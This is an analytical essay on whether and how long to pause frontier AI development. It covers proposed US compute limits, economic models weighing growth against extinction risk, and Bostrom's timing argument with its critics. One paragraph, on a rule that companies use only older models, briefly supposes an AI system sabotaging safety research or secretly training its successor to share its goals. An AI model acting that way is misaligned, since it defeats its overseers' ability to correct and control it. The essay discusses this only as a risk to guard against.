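In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The AI Futures Project responded with *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four measures the government could introduce roughly in order, starting with the simplest.

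The first is a temporary halt. Companies would have to use all their computing power to run models for outside customers, leaving none for training. They could still prepare by generating training data beforehand, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

After that, companies could resume some development under fixed limits. They might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share to improve capabilities would then be paying for research that its competitors could use for free.

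Companies might avoid testing their most advanced methods if publication rules forced them to reveal those methods. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a safety share of 5% and raising it once the rules work. It assumes that even at 25%, safety research would advance capabilities only as much as devoting another 5% of computing power to capabilities would.

Instead of dividing up computing power, the government could require companies to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would also delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage safety research or secretly train its successor to share its own goals. The rule would slow progress most if AI greatly speeds up research, so people who expect steep diminishing returns should expect companies to lose little by using older models.

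The AI Futures Project considered a direct limit on risk the best option in principle. Independent assessors inside each company would estimate the danger of its activities, and the government might allow a 1% existential risk per month. By comparison, US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Under such a limit on AI risk, companies could lower their risk in ways other than slowing down, for example by using a less efficient but safer design.

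To illustrate the limit, the AI Futures Project supposes that the chance of AI takeover could fall from 75% at full speed to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. If a one-year delay caused the whole reduction, κ would be about 63%. But these numbers are only an example, and much of the reduction would come from safer designs, better monitoring and other precautions.

A limit on risk also requires assessors to estimate danger accurately, and the difficulty of doing that is what makes κ so uncertain. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Computing power is much easier to check. By December, Lifland preferred limits on the computing power used for AI research over rules that depended on judging whether each model was safe enough.

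The domestic plan is meant to prepare for a much longer international slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040.

### Learning about harms before adopting

Economists have also studied when it makes sense to wait for more information about a new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy in which each industry can switch to a technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. Some industries that have switched by then will be unable to switch back. An industry should adopt the technology once

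gain today > μ · λ · η · loss after a disaster

Here μ is the chance that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which disaster strikes if it is, and η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. The loss includes all future damage plus the output that the old technology would have produced, minus what the new one still produces.

Each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with a 20% chance of disaster (μ) and an arrival rate of 5% a year (λ), so a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average. The estimated chance of disaster then falls only to 19.2% after one quiet year and 8.4% after twenty. The first year's fall is about 4% of the starting estimate, so learning at this rate resembles a κ of about 4%.

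With these numbers, the best policy is to adopt the technology very gradually. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Faster growth calls for more caution partly because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

Faster growth also reduces the share of the technology's total value that people lose by waiting. At a 4% discount rate, people who go a year without a technology that grows 2.6% a year lose 1.4% of its total value. If it grows 3.8% a year, they lose only 0.2%, because nearly all the value lies in the distant future.

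Pausing the development of better AI would cost more than this, however, because in the model the technology keeps improving while industries wait to adopt it. Halting development for a year would delay all later benefits, reducing their value by about 4% at either growth rate. The result also depends on disasters being very harmful. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

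Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not they use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* shows that if people instead discover harms mainly by using AI, they should generally adopt it faster so they can find problems and respond, especially if they can reverse the decision.

This is a good argument for keeping existing models in use during a pause. It is a much weaker argument for building models that could cause human extinction, because nobody could learn from that mistake. Acemoglu and Lensman's model does not fully capture extinction, since it represents a disaster as lost output that additional consumption can offset.

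### Can slower growth increase total risk?

A pause might also prolong other dangers. For example, there is some risk of nuclear war every year that countries have nuclear weapons. Economists call this a state risk because it depends on how long the world stays in a dangerous state. A transition risk, by contrast, comes from introducing a new technology and disappears once the technology is established.

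Slower growth increases total state risk because the world spends longer at each stage. Its effect on transition risk depends on whether faster growth makes each step more dangerous. *Strategy* (2026), an essay on growth and existential risk, quotes a passage saying that faster progress leaves the total risk from dangerous experiments unchanged if it only brings them forward, but raises that risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

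A simple calculation combines the two risks. Suppose technology has to advance by a fixed amount before the world is safe. Let g be the growth rate of technology, s the state risk per year, and c · g² the transition risk per year. The time needed is proportional to 1/g, so total risk is proportional to

s/g + c · g

The first term falls as growth speeds up, while the second rises. Total risk is lowest when g = √(s/c). Slowing growth reduces the risk if growth is faster than this, but increases it if growth is already slower.

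*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) finds that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. One reason is that new technology can protect people from older dangers. Another is that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so risk may first rise with economic development and later fall.

These results are stronger evidence against general stagnation than against a pause on frontier AI. In the 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner found that speeding up all technologies together usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. A pause on AI would slow one dangerous technology while research on vaccines, security and AI safety continued. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* argues that even general stagnation might be better than growth if risk is low today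 and would have to reach a very high peak before falling.

Any existential risk that better AI would have removed must be subtracted from the gain. Alexander forecasts a 50% chance of extinction or severe decline over a century without AI. Spread evenly, that is about 0.7 percentage points a year, a rough upper figure for the risk a pause would add. By comparison, a one-year pause removes 1.8 points when κ is 20%. A short pause would add far less than 0.7 points of existential risk a year, because little of the danger would come soon and much of it is decline rather than extinction.

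## How to weigh lost growth against survival

A pause would reduce consumption in return for a lower chance that everyone dies. Comparing the two requires a dollar value for survival, which governments already use when deciding how much to spend on safer roads or cleaner air. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) applies this figure to AI. A 40-year-old American can expect to live about 40 more years, so $10 million comes to about $250,000 per year of life. That is about six times the roughly $40,000 that the average American consumes in a year.

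### When growth is worth the risk

In Jones's simplest model, consumption grows at rate g while AI is running, and each year it runs carries a chance δ (delta) of human extinction. People decide in advance how long to run it. All the growth and all the risk then come at once, and if humanity survives, people consume the same amount every year from then on.

Let u(c) be the well-being a person gets from consuming c in a year, counting death as zero. Running AI for one more year costs δ · u(c) on average. It also raises consumption by g · c, and each extra unit adds u′(c) to well-being. Another year is therefore worthwhile as long as

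δ · u(c) ≤ g · c · u′(c)

Dividing both sides by c · u′(c) gives

δ · v ≤ g

Here v = u(c) / (c · u′(c)) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about six today. The rule does not depend on the size of the population or the length of the future, because extinction and lost growth would both affect everyone forever.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10% and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six years of consumption. The expected loss is 6%, which is less than the 10% growth, so people should start AI and run it until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption. If the annual risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and they should never start. Jones made up both risk figures, and experts' estimates differ by much more than a factor of two.

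How long AI should run at a 1% risk depends on risk aversion, γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | Years of running AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
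| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With log utility, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If they are more risk-averse, with a γ of 2, they should stop using AI after less than five years.

Rich and poor people would also choose differently. With a γ of 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. That person would gain from starting AI at a 2% annual risk that the average American should reject.

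The model assumes that growth stops when AI is switched off. Houlden (2024) added ordinary growth of 2% a year whenever AI is off, in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. People then give up less growth by switching AI off, and they have a better future to lose. With a γ close to 1, the best length of time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15. With a γ of 2 or 3, people should never start AI, even at an annual risk of 1%.

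### How much better consumption can make life

The results for a γ of 2 or more follow from a ceiling on well-being. If γ is 2 and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the formula for well-being is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

where today's average consumption is 1. Well-being today is 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Limitless wealth would therefore make life just a sixth better, which is not worth a large chance of death. With a γ of 3, it would make life only a twelfth better.

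Jones used a second model to find the largest one-time risk worth taking. In this model, switching on AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10%, and the only alternative is never to use it.

| γ | Largest acceptable risk, 10% growth | Largest acceptable risk, infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Even immediate infinite consumption barely raises the acceptable risk if γ is 2 or 3, but if γ is exactly 1, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds the latter result unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses a γ above 1.

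The ceiling may be too low, however. Houlden mentions the economist Philip Trammell's objection that new products change what money can buy. An infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine, so the highest attainable well-being has risen and could rise again. If AI would invent many such products, these cutoffs understate its benefits.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find a much lower tolerance for risk. They suppose that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% and that people discount the future at 3% a year. People should then accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45% with log utility, but only 0.28% with a γ of 1.5. If extinction were certain but came later, AI would be worthwhile only if humanity survived for at least about 196 years.

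Those low limits depend heavily on the value of life assumed in the model. The results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would have no value. With a γ of 1.5, that makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption, the same growth and discount rates would give a limit of about 16%. The study is good evidence that the shape of the utility function matters, but its low limits are hard to reconcile with how people trade money against risk in ordinary life.

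### Break-even points for a one-year pause

Jones's rule also gives the smallest reduction in extinction risk that would justify a pause. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction is as bad as losing 6% of consumption forever, so the break-even reduction is the permanent loss from the pause divided by six. The next table shows this reduction for the three one-year pauses described earlier, along with the κ each would need to break even, where κ is the rate at which a year of pause cuts existential risk.

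| | Growth rises to 2.5% | Research effort rises tenfold | Growth rises to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent permanent loss | 0.5% | 1.2% | 7.8% |
| Break-even risk reduction, percentage points | 0.08 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| κ needed if the risk starts at 10% | 0.8% | 2% | 14% |
| κ needed if the risk starts at 1% | 9% | 22% | impossible |

These calculations are approximate, and Jones does not report them. With an initial risk of 10%, a pause is easy to justify in the first two cases, because even the low κ of 3.5% implied by Karnofsky's view is above the break-even value in both. At 10% growth, 3.5% would be far too low, but the 46% implied by Amodei's view would be more than enough. If the initial risk is only 1%, a one-year pause cannot break even at 10% growth, because it would have to remove more risk than there is.

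For short pauses, the required κ hardly depends on length. Halving the pause roughly halves both the output lost and the risk removed.

The figure of six is uncertain. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses a higher estimate of consumption, $56,000 a year, so the same $10 million equals about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 years of consumption for each of 40 years of life. Using 4.5 instead of six raises every break-even point by a third.

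Other corrections lower the break-even points. If growth of 10% lasts only 20 years, the equivalent permanent loss is 2.5%, and a pause has to remove only 0.4 points of risk. Dividing by six also ignores that after decades of 10% growth, people would be so much richer that extra consumption would matter less to them and they would have more to lose by dying. Applying Jones's utility functions to the whole growth path, with a 2% discount rate, lowers the break-even point for permanent 10% growth from 1.3 points to about 0.7 with log utility and 0.2 with a γ of 2.

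A pause also postpones whatever risk remains. At a 2% discount rate, postponing a 10% risk by a year is worth as much as reducing it by 0.2 percentage points, because everyone is sure of one more year before the danger arrives. This alone would roughly offset the losses from the pause in the first two cases, even if nobody used the time to make AI safer.

### Spending on safety

If survival is worth this much, other ways of making AI safer may also be worth a lot of money. Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up almost 4% of GDP to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per person. This estimate counts only people alive today.

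Jones then estimates how much society should spend on AI safety over the next decade. In the main example, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year of GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Across many simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged above 8%, though it was zero when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

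These percentages look too high given the paper's own assumptions. Jones calculates that removing all of the avoidable risk would be worth 0.6 years of GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost almost 1.6 years of GDP. The model seems to weigh ten years of spending against the well-being people would lose in a single year. The simpler calculation avoids this problem and still implies that people should be willing to pay a lot for any measure that reliably lowers the risk.

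A pause and safety spending would also make each other more effective. The spending would fund more research during the pause, which raises κ, and the pause would give that research time to produce results before the next models arrive.

### Pauses in models of growth and risk

Houlden used Jones's framework to study pauses. In one example, AI raises growth to 30% and carries a 1% annual risk, and a six-month pause lowers that annual risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The best result was a 3.27% gain in the total value of the future. In most cases Houlden tried, the pause caused a loss, typically around 0.4%. It helped only when γ was low and either people gave the distant future a lot of weight or the pause lowered the annual risk by a tenth.

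Houlden then let people choose the length of the pause. If each year of waiting cut the annual risk by about 10%, the best pause lasted 5 years in one case and 13 in another, lowering the annual risk to 0.6% and 0.27%. In many other cases, not pausing was best in the original results.

In August 2025, Houlden added a notice that the program behind these results contained an error. It searched for the best pause only near its starting point, so it could miss a better one further away. The corrected program finds that a pause is best in some cases where the original found none. The error matters because a short pause can make people worse off even when a much longer one would make them better off.

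Timing also matters in the economist Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which models a one-year pause of all science. Scientific progress makes people richer and healthier, but it may also bring a "time of perils" in which new technology raises the annual risk of death. If this period has not begun, a pause postpones it, which can be worth more than the lost progress. If it has begun, or if scientists have already published the dangerous knowledge, a pause comes too late to postpone it, and science is worth continuing unless death is certain.

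For AI, this means a pause can help only with dangers that depend on more capable models. It does little about harms that existing models can already cause, such as helping criminals break into computer networks. However, Clancy's pause also stops research on defences, so his result is weaker evidence against a pause in which safety research continues.

### Counting the lives that AI could save

The benefit of AI considered so far is extra consumption, which matters less and less as people get richer. If AI also improves medicine and saves lives, that benefit can be measured in lives, just as extinction risk can, and the ceiling on well-being does not reduce it.

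Jones considers a case in which AI halves the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The largest acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% with a γ of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with a γ of 3. Longer life accounts for most of these increases. At Jones's discount rate, halving the death rate makes a life worth a third more, so people should accept a risk of up to 25% for longer life alone.

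Delaying medical progress also raises the break-even points for a pause. If AI would halve a 1% death rate as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would let 0.5% of people die who would otherwise have lived. On average, a 0.5-point increase in the chance of extinction would kill as many people. Adding this to the three break-even points raises them to 0.6, 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points. With an initial risk of 10%, a pause reaches the last of these if κ is about 20%, up from 14%.

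This addition is probably too large for near-term AI. Most people who die in a given year are old, so each of them loses fewer years than the average person would lose to extinction, unless AI could also reverse ageing. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Many people consider it worse, and Jones notes that this view would lower the acceptable risk.

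### Bostrom's case for launching soon

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the medical argument much further. About 170,000 people die every day, and without enormous advances in medicine everyone now alive will die too. He therefore compares building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a fatal illness.

Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. The annual chance of death would be so low that people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If p is the chance that AI kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

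(1 − p) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97%.

This calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research makes a later launch less dangerous. Let m₀ be today's annual chance of death, 2.5%, and m₁ the chance after a successful launch, about 0.07%. Bostrom's model recommends waiting as long as

κ · p > m₀ · (1 − p) − m₁

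The left side is the risk that another year of safety research removes. The right side is mainly the chance of dying during that year, multiplied by the chance that a launch would have succeeded. The table shows the waiting times under this model for three values of κ.

| κ | Initial risk 10% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% a year | launch now | launch now | 6 years |
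| 20% a year | launch now | 3 years | 8 years |
| 46% a year | 1.5 years | 3 years | 5 years |

A long wait makes sense only when the risk is high. The wait worth making is also longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it improves very quickly, a short wait provides most of the benefit.

With an initial risk of 10%, a one-year pause has to reduce risk by about 2.2 percentage points to be worthwhile in this model, which requires a κ of about 25%. This is a larger reduction than any of the three growth cases requires. Someone who expects AI to end ageing should therefore require a much larger reduction in risk to support a pause than someone who only expects AI to make people richer.

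Several refinements change the waiting times but not this overall pattern. Discounting future years of life at 3% lengthens the wait, because the benefit of living to 1,400 lies mostly in the distant future. For a 10% risk and a κ of 20%, the best wait rises from zero to about three months. A better quality of life after the launch shortens the wait. Bostrom also allows for people who value an extra decade less if they already expect to live for centuries, which makes them more cautious.

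The best launch date also differs from person to person. At a κ of 20%, someone with 10 years left to live should want to launch once the risk falls to about 33%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it is about 7%. Bostrom adds that sick and poor people have less to lose and more to gain, so giving their interests extra weight favours an earlier launch.

### Pausing just before launch

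Bostrom does not conclude that a pause is always a mistake. In a more detailed model, safety research advances quickly once AI developers have a system that could become superintelligent, because they can study the system and use it to help with the research. Progress is fastest for weeks or months, then continues somewhat more slowly for about a year. After that, researchers run out of easy problems.

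In that case, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers can also test the system, they should base the length of the pause on the results instead of fixing it in advance.

Like other proposals to pause late, this plan requires companies and governments to stop just when AI has become extremely valuable. It also assumes the system is not dangerous before launch, even though its developers would already be running it for research.

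Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. A pause that exempted national security could move AI development into the military, where fewer outsiders can check it. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. A pause could also go on indefinitely if the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead, because such a pause would end when a competitor caught up. But that lead is currently only a few months.

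### Objections to counting only people now alive

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Bostrom's argument reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the argument counts only people now alive and mostly considers how long and how well they live, not what they want. Many people care about their descendants or the survival of humanity. Häggström expects that most of them would reject even a 1% chance of extinction in return for living to 1,000.

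Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but Häggström thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they risk everyone's lives.

Other critics point out that the model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to a plan certain to kill 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would consider that plan monstrous. The gamble may be even worse, because the plan would leave survivors who could have descendants, while the gamble would probably leave nobody.

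Bostrom has replied that a 97% risk is not acceptable just because taking it would raise life expectancy, and that the simple model leaves out how fairly people share the risk. He considers the interests of people now alive only one part of a more complete moral view, and he points out that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. The paper argues that concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, since young people would want AI sooner for their parents' sake while old people would want it later for their grandchildren's. It also states that its models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

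These replies defend the models as an exercise, but they also limit what we can conclude from the models about a pause. Even a modest concern for later generations greatly changes the best launch date. With an initial risk of 20% and a κ of 20%, people who care only about their own lives should wait three years and launch at a risk of 11%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, they could wait 11 years and launch at a risk of 2%.

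### Falling productivity in medical research

Bostrom's results also depend on how much AI would improve medicine. A past ninefold rise in research effort on new drugs brought little increase in approvals, so AI might not save many more lives if it simply did ten times as much of the same research.

A life expectancy of 1,400 years requires medicine to stop ageing, which no research has yet done. Bostrom also gives a much more modest example, in which people live 20 years longer than they otherwise would. Even that gain would take about 70 years at the pace of US progress between 1973 and 1982.

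If AI would add 20 years to people's lives instead of letting them live for 1,400 years, the largest risk worth taking to build it now rather than never falls from 97% to 33%. For an initial risk of 10% and a κ of 20%, the best wait under Bostrom's formula rises from zero to about five years. A one-year pause then has to remove only about 0.6 percentage points of risk to break even, down from 2.2.

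Past data cannot rule out a much larger gain. AI could open a new field in which discoveries are easy at first, as cancer research seems to have been until the mid-1980s. Treatments that slow ageing might also prevent many diseases at once, whereas most past research dealt with one disease at a time. These possibilities are speculative, but even a small chance of ending ageing adds a lot to life expectancy. For example, someone with a 10% chance of living 1,400 more years and a 90% chance of living 60 more would have a life expectancy of 194 more years.

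Slow medical progress can also weaken the case for a pause. If human researchers were about to cure ageing, waiting for safer AI would be less dangerous. In Bostrom's example, medicine reduces the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for AI with no more risk of dying than they would face in ten years at today's death rate. Falling research productivity makes such a breakthrough less likely without AI, so waiting remains dangerous for people who are old or ill.

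However, existing models could keep helping medical researchers during a pause, and clinical trials would delay part of the progress from better models anyway.

### The weight of future generations

The weight given to people not yet born makes the largest difference. Jones lowered the discount rate so that the distant future counted for more. With a γ of 2 and no improvement in medicine, the largest acceptable extinction risk in exchange for infinite consumption fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. With a γ of 3, it fell from 2.6% to 0.9%. As the discount rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk, because extinction would destroy an unlimited future.

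If AI also halves the death rate, the result reverses and people should accept a risk of about 91%. In Jones's model, the birth rate stays the same, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. Jones shows that even if the same number of people are born each year, AI that doubles how long they live would eventually double the population. Someone who adds up everyone's well-being should then accept a risk of up to 50%.

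The prospect of longer lives is an argument against giving up AI forever, but not against a temporary pause. As long as the world survives and eventually builds AI, later generations will live just as long as they would have without the pause. Only the benefits that would have come during the delay are lost. Someone who gives all generations equal weight should therefore care much more about whether AI goes well than about when it arrives.

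Bostrom himself made this argument in 2003. He counted all the people who might live if humanity settled other parts of the universe, and calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Häggström has also been uneasy about this kind of reasoning. A decade ago, he warned that politicians should not take Bostrom's enormous figures for the value of the future literally.

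Even on this view, waiting forever is a mistake if other dangers threaten humanity in the meantime. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Damon Binder in which people should wait until another year of safety research removes no more risk than a year of waiting adds. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 10%, κ is 20%, and a superintelligence would end all other existential risks. If those other risks add up to 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 15 years, and the risk from AI falls to 0.5%. If they add up to 0.7% a year, the rough upper figure from Alexander's forecast, the best wait is about five years, and the risk from AI falls to 3.4%.

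Diminishing returns to safety research make the outcome worse but don't necessarily shorten the wait. If the risk from AI halves each time total safety research quadruples, as in the earlier example, other risks of 0.1% a year would again justify waiting about 15 years. But the risk from AI would still be over 3% after that wait.
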